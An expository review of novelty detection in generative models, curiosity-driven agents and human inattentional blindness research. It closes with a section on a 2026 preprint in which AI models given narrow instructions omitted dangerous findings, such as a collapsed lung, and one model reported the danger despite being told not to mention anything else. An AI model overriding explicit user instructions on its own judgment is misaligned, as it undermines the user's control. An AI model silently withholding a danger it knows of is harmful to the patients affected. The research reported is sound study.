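Better models should gradually solve the problem if its cause is poor training, and there is some evidence that training is partly to blame. The usual training method heavily penalises a model for giving a low density to real examples, but hardly penalises it for spreading some probability over regions where no real examples occur. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) describes an experiment in which the true distribution was known. Almost all real samples lay in the typical set of each trained model, but only about 40 per cent of the models' own samples lay in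 the typical set of the true distribution. Models trained from different random starting points spread probability over different wrong regions, so comparing several of them can expose some of the errors.

A model can also give probability to unfamiliar inputs because of the noise distribution it starts from. Glow usually starts from a single bell-shaped cloud of noise, while real pictures often form separate clusters, such as trousers and trainers. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) point out in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that stretching one cloud to cover two clusters leaves density between them. In a two-dimensional example, points between the clusters had an average log density of −4.87, not far below the −3.25 of points inside them. Starting from two clouds lowered the average between the clusters to −40.11.

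The same change made models trained on trousers and trainers give much lower densities to handwritten digits. But the method requires sorting the training pictures into groups first, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because a full collection would need many groups. Models trained on trousers alone, with a single cloud, also gave digits a high density, so separate clusters don't fully explain the problem.

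Some much simpler models don't make the mistake of scoring house numbers as more probable than the photographs they were trained on. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) fitted an ordinary bell curve in 3,072 dimensions to the CIFAR-10 photographs. This model captures only how bright each pixel tends to be and how pairs of pixels vary together, yet it separated the photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 1.0. In the entropy equation, D was so large for house numbers that their low entropy could not make up for it.

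More flexible models fitted the data better but were often worse detectors. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the unfamiliar, the bell curve scored 0.865. A small flow scored 0.918, but a much larger version scored 0.735, and the flow that assigned one of the highest densities to clothing scored 0.5, no better than guessing. The density a generative model assigns to familiar data is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect anything else.

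Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model would not be enough, because density depends on how someone chooses to describe the data. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 1 centimetre. Every square has the same density when described by side length, but when described by area, a square with a side of 0.1 centimetres has ten times the density of one with a side of 1 centimetre, because squaring packs the shorter lengths into a narrower range of areas. The squares and their probabilities are the same in both descriptions, but an alarm for low density could single out the large squares only when they are described by area.

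Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable way of describing the inputs can give every possible input the same density, or rank inputs in any order. Typicality tests have the same problem because they also use densities. An engineer therefore has to assume something about which differences matter. Choosing pixels as the description already makes such an assumption, though rarely a deliberate one.

The proof applies to continuous quantities, but a language model assigns probabilities to discrete tokens, and renaming the tokens does not change those probabilities. The entropy problem still applies to text, because a page that repeats one word is easier to predict than a page of a good novel, no matter how unusual the repetitive page is.

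### Autoencoders that copy what they have never met

Many practical anomaly detectors avoid densities and instead use the error an autoencoder makes when it rebuilds an input from a short code. Engineers assume the autoencoder will rebuild only the kind of thing it trained on. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption is false because an autoencoder can perfectly rebuild anomalies far from any normal data.

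The simplest case is a linear autoencoder, which uses only multiplication and addition. Suppose a boiler has two gauges, for temperature and pressure, which normally rise and fall together on a scale from 0 to 1. The autoencoder has to compress both readings into one number, so it learns to store their average and output it twice. If the gauges read 0.6 and 0.4, it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, and the squared error is 0.02. If both gauges read 100, it outputs 100 and 100, and the error is zero. An alarm based on this error would react to a slight disagreement between the gauges but not to dangerously high temperature and pressure.

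The autoencoder has learned a relationship between the readings but not the range in which it held, so an anomaly produces an error only if it breaks the relationship. Larger autoencoders are not linear, but many are made of linear pieces, so they can extrapolate in similar ways. Bouman and Heskes report such failures with both tables of measurements and real pictures, and warn that the failures could be dangerous in safety-critical applications.

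The engineer can shorten the code so that the autoencoder rebuilds fewer anomalies, but then it also rebuilds normal inputs less well and false alarms increase. The engineer can also train it explicitly not to rebuild unfamiliar inputs. The normalized autoencoder in the table above, built specifically for detection, was by far the best at recognising faces as unfamiliar, but it generates pictures less well in return.

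### Videos of impossible events

Prediction errors can be much more useful when the comparison is fair. Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long the infants look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues at Meta adapted this method for machines in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025).

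Researchers tested V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicts the numbers its own network would use to represent the hidden parts, rather than their pixels. This lets it leave out details that are hard to predict and rarely important, such as the exact movement of leaves.

The researchers gave V-JEPA the beginning of a video, had it predict the representation of what came next, and measured surprise by the size of the error. Each impossible video had a closely matched possible one. In one type of pair, an object disappears behind a screen, and when the screen is out of the way, the object is either still there or gone. The model passed if its error was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would pass 50 per cent of the time.

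V-JEPA passed on 98 per cent of the pairs in the IntPhys test, 66 per cent in GRASP and 62 per cent in InfLevel-lab. Models that predict pixels, and multimodal language models that answered in words, scored closer to chance. Versions of V-JEPA trained on only a week of video still did better than chance. No one had taught the model physics or told it which events were impossible, so these results are good evidence that a system trained only to predict can detect some violations of what it has learned.

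The pairs also avoid the problem Glow had. Both videos in a pair show nearly the same scene, so they have about the same complexity, and the difference between their errors comes mostly from the impossible event. A warehouse camera has no matched video in which everything goes normally. Its operator would have to choose a threshold for the error, and a busy but harmless scene might exceed it more often than a quiet scene in which a box vanishes.

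The events in these tests were impossible, but they involved ordinary objects and movements. How far the result extends is also uncertain. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues built similar tests with more complex and realistic scenes. Most models they tested scored at about chance, while people were almost always right.

### Agents that seek out prediction error

Some researchers have used prediction error to make artificial agents explore. An agent in a maze may take thousands of steps before it finds the exit and earns a reward, so it gets little guidance on the way. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak and colleagues (2017) gave agents an additional reward for reaching situations they predicted badly. A corridor becomes predictable after a few visits and no longer earns the agent the extra reward, which encourages it to explore new places.

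This fails if something in the maze is unpredictable however often the agent looks at it. Suppose a television on the wall shows one of 1,000 pictures at random every second. Each picture carries about 10 bits of surprise, even after a year of watching. The familiar corridor gives almost no reward, so the agent maximises its reward by staying in front of the television. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put such a television into a simulated maze and let the agents change the channel. They took much longer to learn to reach the goal.

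The television poses the same problem as the flickering leaves. Lowering the precision assigned to the errors it causes would help only if the agent could tell that those errors will never shrink. One approach, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for getting better at prediction rather than for making errors. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its predictions never improve. Improvement is hard to measure in practice because it can be slow and uneven.

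*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, also by Burda and colleagues (2018), avoids having to predict the future. It uses a network with fixed random connections, which turns each view into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce that list. Its error is large for unfamiliar views and shrinks for those it has met often:

reward = ‖ learned output − fixed output ‖²

The numbers are meaningless, but they depend only on the current view, so they are predictable in principle. An agent that keeps seeing the same 1,000 pictures will eventually learn the right output for each, and the television stops earning it a reward. A screen of true static would take longer because every view is new. The static would be novel in the strict sense but contain nothing worth discovering, so even a perfect novelty detector would need some measure of what matters.

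### Unfamiliar things that look familiar

The best detectors in the table are good at separating collections of pictures that look very different, but they have much more trouble with a new kind of thing that resembles the old ones. CIFAR-100 contains the same sort of small colour photographs as CIFAR-10, but in different categories. Serrà and colleagues' correction, which worked well for house numbers, raised Glow's score on CIFAR-100 only from 0.582 to 0.736. Even this overstates its ability to notice new categories, because unseen photographs from the familiar categories scored 0.618 when they should have scored 0.5. With a PixelCNN model, the correction made practically no difference (0.526 and 0.535). The typicality test flagged only about a fifth of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 pictures.

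A single score for the whole picture mostly reflects colour, edges and texture. These are about as predictable as usual in an unfamiliar animal with ordinary fur, so the score can fail to show that the animal is unfamiliar. The lower layers of Li, Tang and Bogacz's network had the same difficulty with 9s and 4s.

Many detectors therefore use the higher layers of an image classifier. Some flag an input when the classifier is unsure of its answer, and others when its internal representation is far from those of the training pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither uncertainty nor distance measures unfamiliarity. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that distinguishes the two. It may also be unsure about an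 ordinary dog that looks a little like a cat. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training with examples of outliers did not remove the problem.

Training with outliers helps when the unexpected input resembles them. This makes it a reasonable precaution for known hazards, but the engineer still has to list in advance what might go wrong.

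## When attention is on another task

The detectors in the previous section score every picture they receive, but people usually look at a scene for a particular purpose and may pay little attention to anything that doesn't serve it. Psychologists study this by giving people a demanding task, adding an object that nobody mentioned, and asking afterwards whether they noticed it. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to report such an object even though it was clearly visible.

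The brain recordings left open whether a large, surprising object attracts attention by itself. In these experiments, it often did not. But the object is usually both unattended and unexpected, so it takes further experiments to find out which of the two makes people miss it. People who say they noticed nothing may also have seen more than they report.

### Umbrellas, crosses and gorillas

In the 1970s, Ulric Neisser and colleagues superimposed films of two teams playing ball, so that the players seemed to pass through each other. People who pressed a key each time one team passed the ball often missed a woman walking through the game with an umbrella. In *Failures of Awareness*, a chapter of Noba's online psychology textbook, Daniel Simons recalls that researchers dismissed the implications for decades because the films looked so odd. He and Christopher Chabris therefore filmed both teams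 together with a single camera. The gorilla in their film looked solid, stopped to face the viewers, and stayed on screen for nine seconds.

Arien Mack and Irvin Rock, who published their experiments as a book in 1998, used a much shorter test. A cross appears briefly, and people judge which of its arms is longer. After a few trials, a shape appears with the cross, and the experimenters ask people whether they noticed anything new. They then usually repeat the display and tell people to ignore the cross. If nearly everyone then sees the shape, it was visible enough, so the earlier misses must have had another cause. People missed the shape especially often when the cross was off to one side and the shape appeared exactly where they were looking.

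Steven Most and colleagues (2001) had people watch black and white shapes drifting around a computer window and keep track of the black ones. A bright red cross, the only coloured object, then moved across the window for five seconds. Chabris and colleagues (2011) had people jog behind a runner past a staged fight. The experiment was prompted by the case of a Boston police officer who ran past a brutal beating during a chase. A court convicted him of lying when he said he had not seen it. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists search for nodules in lung scans that also contained an image of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule.

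| Experimenters | Task | Unexpected object or event | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mack and Rock | Compare the arms of a cross | A small shape | Over 80% in some versions |
| Simons and Chabris | Count passes by the white team | A gorilla | About 50% |
| Most and colleagues | Track black shapes | A red cross | About 30% |
| Chabris and colleagues | Follow a runner | A fight | 44% by day, 65% at night |
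| Drew, Võ and Wolfe | Search lung scans for nodules | A gorilla | 83% |

A small change to the task or the object can triple the miss rate, so the rows do not rank the objects by how hard they are to see. Most people would not predict these results. In one survey, nearly 90 per cent believed they would spot the gorilla.

Other researchers have adapted the design to hearing and found that people following one conversation often miss a voice repeating "I am a gorilla". *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) adapts the design to AI models.

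### The same surprise under different tasks

Experimenters can isolate the effect of attention by keeping the unexpected object the same and changing the task. Viewers who keep separate counts of bounced and aerial passes notice the gorilla less often than viewers who keep a single count. *Blinded by the load* describes an experiment in which people tracked moving letters while an unexpected cross moved straight across the screen. When the letters moved slowly, 71 per cent of people noticed the cross, but only 32 per cent did when the letters moved faster. People had no more reason to expect a cross at one speed than at the other.

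A person's skill at the task seems to matter less than its difficulty. Simons and Melinda Jensen found that some people could track objects at more than twice the speed others could, but the better trackers were no more likely to notice something unexpected.

What people are trying to ignore also affects what they miss. In an experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025), people counted how often either the black or the white squares in a display bounced off its edges. An extra circle or triangle, also black or white, then crossed the display for five seconds. People missed it 28.7 per cent of the time when it was the colour they were following, and 86.6 per cent of the time when it was the colour they were ignoring. Both colours were on the screen throughout, so neither was unexpected.

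In a later version, everyone followed the white squares and the extra shape was orange or green. About 29 per cent missed it, about the same as for a shape in the attended colour. So an object may not need to resemble what people are looking for to be noticed, as long as it does not resemble what they are trying to ignore. The comparison is only rough, because bright orange and green also stand out more than black and white. But this explanation fits the original film, where the gorilla was as dark as the players most viewers were ignoring.

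People can filter by meaning as well as colour. In *Setting sights higher*, Most (2013) had people track either letters or numbers and ignore the other category. As Clement et al. (2019) describe it, an unexpected letter or number then moved across the display, and people noticed it more often if it belonged to the category they were tracking. Those tracking numbers noticed a 3 more often than an E, while those tracking letters noticed the E more often. A 3 looks much like a backwards E, so shape alone can hardly explain the difference.

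### The same task with different expectations

Ward and Scholl (2015) kept the task constant and let expectations change. Once people knew about the extra object, they correctly reported it on two further trials. On the next trial, they missed it more often if its shape had changed than if it had stayed the same. Knowing that something extra could appear was therefore not always enough for them to notice it. They seem to have learned to expect one particular shape. They may also have begun to look for that shape, in which case the expectation worked by directing their attention.

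Persuh and Melara showed a face alone on the screen, and most people didn't notice it even though nothing was competing with it at that moment. Of the eight people who noticed something, only four recognised a face. The other four later picked a clock from a set of possible answers, so an unexpected object can be misidentified as well as missed. But the participants were probably attending to the wrong place, so this is weaker evidence that expectation matters on its own than expectation-based blindness, in which people attend to the right place.

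### When surprise helps

Horstmann and Ansorge (2016), in *Surprise capture and inattentional blindness*, report that being unexpected can make an object easier to notice, which it never did in the experiments described so far. They showed people only two objects at a time, so that the new one could not stand out from a large group. People frequently noticed an object with a feature that violated their expectations, even if it looked nothing like the target of their task. Noticing also depended on how strongly the object violated those expectations. Horstmann and Ansorge conclude that inattentional blindness is less likely when an object matches what the person is looking for or conflicts with what the person expects. They call the second effect *surprise capture*.

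This is easier to reconcile with the gorilla if "unexpected" can mean either that the observer did not predict an object or that the object contradicts a definite prediction. If the same two grey discs have appeared on every trial, a green disc contradicts a precise prediction about colour. In a ball game, dark figures keep crossing the screen in ways that nobody can predict in detail, so another dark figure contradicts much less. The opposing process theory makes a similar distinction, because its measure of surprise is large only when the observer had a definite belief to give up.

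Surprise capture is not reliable, though. The red cross was the only coloured thing in Most and colleagues' display, and about three in ten people still missed it. Surprise can even hinder people who are looking for the object. In *Inattentional blindness for a salient target in visual search*, Ernst, Horstmann and colleagues had people search for an O among Cs with small gaps. After 32 of these difficult searches, the gaps became large. This made the O much more conspicuous, but people searched considerably less efficiently, perhaps because they kept inspecting the letters closely, as every earlier trial had required.

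### What a "no" means

Researchers usually count a miss when someone answers "no" after being asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker and colleagues give several reasons why people might say no even though they saw something. They may be unsure whether it counted as unusual, doubt that they could describe it if asked, or worry that the experimenters will think they were neglecting the task.

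*Signal detection theory* separates what people can detect from how ready they are to report it. It assumes that an observer has some evidence for an extra object on every trial, even when no such object is present, because vision is noisy. The evidence is stronger on average when the object is present, but the ranges with and without it overlap. The observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion.

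*Sensitivity* (d′) is again the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At zero, the observer cannot tell an object from no object. The number c gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive value means that the observer is cautious and prefers to say no. Both come from the hit rate H (how often people say yes when the object is there) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they say yes when it is not):

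d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent becomes about −1.

Most inattentional blindness experiments show the extra object to everyone, so they provide no false-alarm rate, and researchers cannot use them to separate sensitivity from caution. Nartker and colleagues added trials on which nothing extra appeared. In the version with orange and green shapes, 71 per cent of people who were shown a shape reported one, as did about 7 per cent of those who were not. The z values are 0.55 and −1.45, so sensitivity (d′) is 2.0 and the criterion (c) is 0.45. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, people would have missed the shape 16 per cent of the time instead of 29 per cent, but they would also have reported a non-existent shape 16 per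 cent of the time.

| Extra object | Said no when it was there | Said yes when it was not | d′ | c | Misses if c were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue line, 0.2 seconds | 28% | 11% | 1.81 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Black or white shape, 5 seconds | 57% | 6% | 1.33 | 0.85 | 25% |
| Orange or green shape, 5 seconds | 29% | 7% | 2.01 | 0.45 | 16% |

The last column and the false-alarm rates in the first two rows follow from the published values of d′ and c. On this calculation, caution accounts for between a third and just over half of the misses. People were more cautious about the moving shapes than about the brief line, even though they could watch the shapes for five seconds.

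### What people could report after saying no

Nartker and colleagues ran five online experiments with about 25,000 people in total, each of whom had only one critical trial. The first experiment followed Mack and Rock's cross task. On the fourth trial, a vertical red line appeared with the cross for a fifth of a second, at the left or right of the display. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 (28.6 per cent) said they had noticed nothing unusual.

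The experimenters then told people that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107 people, 68 chose the correct side (63.6 per cent, d′ = 0.51), whereas guessing would be right half of the time. In the second experiment, people who had denied noticing a line also did better than chance at choosing its colour (d′ = 0.38).

In the experiment with moving shapes, people who missed the extra shape retained much less information about it. When it was orange or green, those who denied noticing it had a d′ of 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for whether it was a circle or a triangle, and they could not reliably tell which side it had been on. With those d′ values, someone with no preference for either answer would be right about 52 per cent of the time on colour and 55 per cent on shape. Colour sensitivity was much higher, at 0.82, when the extra shape was black or white, but that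 figure is probably inflated because a person who had followed the black squares and noticed nothing could work out that the extra shape was more likely to have been white.

These results refute the claim that everyone who says no saw nothing. Researchers have often relied on that claim when citing inattentional blindness as evidence that awareness requires attention. Earlier evidence against it was weak. Nartker and colleagues note that in a 2022 meta-analysis, the apparent sensitivity in previous studies disappeared after correction for publication bias. Small studies also cannot detect an effect of this size. Persuh and Melara's two experiments, for instance, included only 10 and 12 people who had missed the object, too few to distinguish slight sensitivity from guessing.

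Being right more often than chance does not prove that people were aware of the object. An eLife reviewer, in comments published with the paper, compared the results to masked priming, in which people say they did not see a picture but can still guess something about it. Nartker and colleagues think their participants had a degraded form of awareness, but they call this tentative. Their main claim is about sensitivity, whether conscious or not.

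### One observer made of thousands of people

Psychologists normally measure sensitivity over many trials with the same person. An inattentional blindness experiment allows only one trial per person, because afterwards the person knows to look out for extra objects. Nartker and colleagues therefore analysed all the participants' answers as if they came from a single observer, which they call a "super subject".

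This composite observer can hide differences between people. The 107 people who denied noticing the line could each have had a little information about its location. Or 29 of them could have seen it clearly and denied it, while the other 78 saw nothing and guessed. Half of the guessers would be right by luck, giving 29 + 39 = 68 correct answers, the same number as in the experiment.

In a calculation published by eLife, another reviewer counted those 29 people as having noticed the line, which lowered the miss rate from 28.6 to 20.9 per cent. The same correction lowered the rate by less than five percentage points in the second and third experiments and by at most 2.6 points in the fifth. On this reading, inattentional blindness is somewhat less common than answers to the usual question suggest, but many people do not see the unexpected object at all.

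Nartker and colleagues reject the division into people who saw the object and people who did not. They argue that visual evidence comes in degrees, and that someone with real evidence for a line on the left can still answer "right" if noise on the right is stronger. A person can also answer wrongly because they pressed the wrong button, or noticed something about the line other than its location. This account of vision is plausible, but the pooled score cannot show that it is correct here, because both accounts predict 68 correct answers.

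In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in their yes or no answers, and these ratings predicted how well they located the line. This would be expected if people had different amounts of information, though a mixture of people who saw the line clearly and people who guessed could also produce it. Even the 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing located the line better than chance, with a d′ of 0.34.

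The second finding is open to dispute. Eighteen of the 204 were also highly confident about which side the line was on, and 14 of them were right. The reviewer who recalculated the miss rates thinks these 18 people probably misread the confidence scale, and that performance would fall to chance without the 14. But removing only the people who answered correctly would be unfair. Judging from the published sensitivity, about 121 of the 204 chose the right side. Removing all 18 leaves roughly 107 correct out of 186, or 58 per cent, which is only just distinguishable from guessing.

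Nartker and colleagues argue that the 18 answers are coherent, since someone can be sure that there was probably nothing there and also sure that, if there was something, it was on the left. They add that if people had misread the scale, they should have done so just as often after saying yes. But only 28 of the 2,677 people who were highly confident that they had noticed something then gave the lowest confidence rating for its location.

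Combining people's responses also requires assumptions about their criteria and about how much the evidence varies. Nartker and colleagues argue that differences in people's criteria would not affect the left-or-right questions and would make the other estimates of sensitivity too low. In the fifth experiment, changing the assumed variability changed d′ only slightly, from 2.01 to 1.90 or 2.12. These checks make it unlikely that the overall result is an artefact, but they do not show how much information each person had.

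Another objection is that the experiments had no final trial in which people ignored the main task and looked for the extra object, so they did not directly measure how visible it was. This matters more for the brief line than for an orange shape that stayed on screen for five seconds. Also, many earlier researchers asked follow-up questions after the first yes-or-no question. A reviewer lists 18 papers that did so, including the gorilla study, and some experimenters described or replayed the event before accepting that a person had missed it. A cautious first answer is therefore a weaker explanation for those results than for experiments that stopped after one question.

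### Two predictive models of inattentional blindness

If an unexpected object causes a prediction error, a predictive system needs some reason to ignore it. One possibility is that the task changes how much weight the error gets. Chapman-Rounds, Lucas and Keller (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness in Visual Search*, built a Bayesian model of this kind. It gives each object a *saliency* score and inspects the objects in order of their scores. For a single feature, such as colour, and with equal confidence about targets and distractors, the score is

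S = π₁ · [ (f − d)² − (f − t)² ] + π₂ · (f − s)²

Here f is the object's feature, and t, d and s are the features expected of a target, of a distractor and from the surroundings. The first part is large if the object looks more like a target than a distractor. The second part is large if the object differs from its surroundings, whatever the task. The weights π₁ and π₂ are precisions.

Suppose the bracket, which is the task part, equals 3 for the target and 1 for an unexpected blue bar, while the squared difference from the surroundings is 1 for the target and 9 for the bar. If both precisions are 1, the target scores 4 and the bar 10, so the model inspects the bar first. If the task part is given more weight by raising its precision to 10, the target scores 31 and the bar 19, so the model inspects the target first, even though the bar is as surprising as before.

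Chapman-Rounds and colleagues found this switch in their simulations. They had the model search for a red, nearly vertical bar among other red bars and added a blue one leaning to the left. The blue bar stood out when the general part of the score dominated, but not when the task dominated. The model also reproduced several classic results about how long people take to find a target. It could explain why a casual viewer sees the gorilla at once and a busy one does not. It also implies that people should miss more unexpected objects as they become more certain about what they are looking for.

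The researchers had not yet tested such predictions on people, and they set the ratio of the precisions by hand. Their second simulation was meant to show that the model finds an unexpected object sooner if the object shares a feature with the task. In the published figures, however, the model took 14 fixations to find a bar at a task-relevant angle and only 2 to find one at an irrelevant angle. The labels may have been swapped, but the result as printed does not support the conclusion. The model also treats looking at an object as noticing it, so it cannot explain how radiologists could look at the gorilla and still miss it.

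In *Asymmetry for shading direction in visual search persists in inattentional blindness*, Han, Shen and Zhang compared a model with people on the same videos of simulated balls with vertical or horizontal shading. People counted how often a ball crossed the midline. Sometimes an unexpected ball appeared with its shading reversed. People detected almost twice as many of these unexpected balls when the shading was vertical as when it was horizontal. Differences in visibility, false alarms or counting accuracy did not explain this.

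The model had learned to predict the next frames of videos by reducing its errors. When Han and colleagues tested it on the videos that people had watched, its prediction errors varied more for the horizontally shaded balls, which people missed more often. If larger errors automatically attracted attention, one might expect people to miss those balls less often. Precision could explain this pattern, because errors that vary more should get less weight. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to expectations that both people and the model derive from the videos.

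The comparison comes from a short conference abstract and concerns only one difference between two kinds of shading. The model in the abstract predicts frames but does not also have to count midline crossings. The comparison may therefore help explain why one unexpected ball is harder to notice than another, but not why counting makes people miss either ball.

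## When an instruction narrows what an AI model reports

Experimenters can also give an AI model a counting task and see what its answer leaves out. In a June 2026 preprint, *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Kwan Soo Shin found that models that could report a danger often did not do so when the user asked about something else. This may resemble human inattentional blindness, or the models may just have been answering the question.

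### Measuring the gap

Each scenario contains a target that the narrow instruction names and a danger that it does not. A model receives the scenario once with an open instruction, such as "report all clinically significant findings", and once with the narrow one. For a single scenario,

gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

where R is 1 if the answer reports the danger and 0 if it does not. The average covers only scenarios in which the open instruction brought the danger out. If a model reports 80 of 100 dangers under the open instruction, and 20 of those 80 under the narrow one, its gap is 60/80, or 0.75. The restriction keeps out dangers that the model could not have reported anyway.

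It also introduces a bias. A model that mentioned dangers at random, half of the time under either instruction, would have a gap of 0.5, because the average leaves out the cases where the model mentioned the danger only under the narrow instruction. This bias hardly matters if the model reports nearly everything under the open instruction, as it did with the written scenarios. It could matter for images, so Shin also counted the cases that the average leaves out.

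### A nodule and a collapsed lung

The main test used 64 written descriptions of chest scans, each of which paired one of eight lung nodules with one of eight dangerous findings. One of these findings was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped in the chest collapses a lung and presses on the heart. Under the open instruction, all four models reported the dangerous finding in nearly every case. When the instruction was to "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule", OpenAI's GPT-4o reported it in 8 per cent of cases and GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported it in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. When the instruction was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else, no model reported any of the dangerous findings.

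The two OpenAI figures are probably too low. Language models judged the answers and read only the first 1,500 characters of each, so a warning at the end of a long work-up did not count. Shin repeated the work-up request three weeks later and had the judges read whole answers. This time, both OpenAI models completed the work-up about nine times in ten but mentioned the danger in only 19 to 20 per cent of cases. Some of the increase in warnings may come from changes to the models in those three weeks.

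The judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also test subjects. This overlap is less worrying because it is fairly easy to tell whether an answer mentions a collapsed lung, and the two judges rarely disagreed. Rescoring Haiku's answers with GPT-4o mini alone changed no rate by more than five percentage points. A bigger limitation is that the 64 cases combine the same eight nodules and eight dangers, so they are not independent. Allowing for this, GPT-4o's rate in the original test could be anywhere from 0 to 23 per cent, and Haiku's from 33 to 73 per cent.

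In 36 driving scenarios, the narrow instruction was to report the status of the vehicle ahead, but something else, such as a child entering the road, created a danger. The four models reported the danger in 58 to 97 per cent of cases, and in 8 to 33 per cent when the instruction forbade them to mention anything but the vehicle's status. Shin attributes the higher rates to more conspicuous hazards. The rates may also be higher because a child in the road affects what the vehicle ahead will do next, so the task partly covers the danger.

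### Stars on chest images

For a test closer to the gorilla experiments, Shin pasted a small yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images. The narrow instruction was to count the pairs of ribs, and the open one was to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

A later audit found that the set repeated two scenes and included an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. The table shows how often each model reported the object in the remaining eight distinct X-ray scenes, with 16 pictures for each kind of object.

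| Model | Star, open | Star, counting ribs | Disc, open | Disc, counting ribs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 56% | 100% | 81% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88% | 50% | 81% | 50% |

While counting, no model reported an object that it had missed under the open instruction, so chance variation cannot explain the differences. The flawed images did not cause them either, although Sonnet's difference for the disc comes from only three pictures.

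The open instruction removed the counting task, but it also told the models that there might be something artificial to find. On images with no added object, GPT-4o reported one in 36 per cent of cases under the open instruction and in none while counting. Hits and false alarms rose together, as they do with a lower criterion for reporting an object. GPT-4o could still distinguish images with an added object from those without (d′ = 1.38), so it was not merely guessing.

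### A model that mentioned the danger anyway

Shin also gave 24 of the radiology scenarios to three larger models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the danger in at most 9 per cent of cases under either narrow instruction. OpenAI's GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, never reported it. But GPT-5 often used up its output limit on reasoning and returned no answer, which left only nine usable comparisons for the ordinary work-up request. With nine omissions out of nine, the true reporting rate could still be as high as about 30 per cent. These nine cases may also be atypical, because they are the ones where GPT-5 reasoned briefly enough to finish.

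Claude Opus 4.8 reported the danger in 83 to 96 per cent of cases. In one answer it mentioned "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". When Shin forbade it to mention other findings or add safety warnings, it still reported the danger in 96 per cent of cases.

In the abstract of the first version, *The Inattentional Gap* (2026), Shin wrote that the effect "appeared in every model tested" and "did not diminish with scale". Shin later revised the abstract to say that the gap ranged from minimal to complete, which fits the data better. A model's developer seems to matter more than its size, since the small Claude Haiku 4.5 reported far more dangers than GPT-4o. Shin suggests that developers differ in how strongly they train models to follow instructions and to raise safety concerns, but only the developers could check this. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its results may be a poor guide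 to OpenAI's current models.

### Were the models only obeying?

When the instruction was to report only the nodule, an answer that left out the collapsed lung did exactly what the user demanded. Someone might still want a medical system to break such an instruction, as Opus 4.8 did, but the zeros in this condition don't show that the models failed to notice the collapsed lung.

A request for a detailed work-up doesn't forbid mentioning other findings. A doctor who received one and knew of a tension pneumothorax would surely mention it, because the patient could die of it long before the nodule mattered. The argument therefore depends on the work-up figures. Following the instruction may explain part of these too, because the request came with a description that included the danger, and a model might assume the user already knew about it. The image test rules out this explanation, but a star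 is harmless and irrelevant to counting ribs, so leaving it out is reasonable.

A better test would hide a real danger in an image and pair it with an ordinary request. Shin tried something similar with unaltered chest X-rays. One model reported an enlarged heart when given the open instruction but didn't mention it when asked to count ribs. But Shin couldn't get reliable figures because the judges disagreed too often and the models refused too many requests.

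Shin answers the objection by arguing that human inattentional blindness also starts with an instruction. People miss the gorilla because an experimenter told them to count passes. In a study that Shin cites, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. On this view, following an instruction narrows attention, so instruction-following and inattention are not competing explanations.

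This is convincing about the cause of the omission, but less so about whether the models failed to notice the danger or only failed to report it. After the film, experimenters ask people whether they noticed anything else, and many say no. Nobody asked Shin's models that question after they gave a narrow answer. If someone had, the models would presumably have named the danger, because the written description would still have been part of their input. A closer human comparison may be a radiologist who sees the collapsed lung but leaves it out of the report, which is as dangerous for the patient as missing it unless somebody asks.

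### What other tests found

The best independent support comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models on images paired with instructions that contained a hidden problem, such as an order to put away "the computer" when there were several on the desk. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the problem in 31 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 35 per cent. When asked about it directly, o3 answered correctly in 83 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 65 per cent.

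These direct questions were yes-or-no, and every item contained a problem, so the right answer was the same throughout each category. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 96 per cent on missing objects, where the answer was always "no", and 3 per cent on contradictions, where it was always "yes". It may have been biased towards answering "no". o3 scored at least 75 per cent in all four categories, so its result is more believable.

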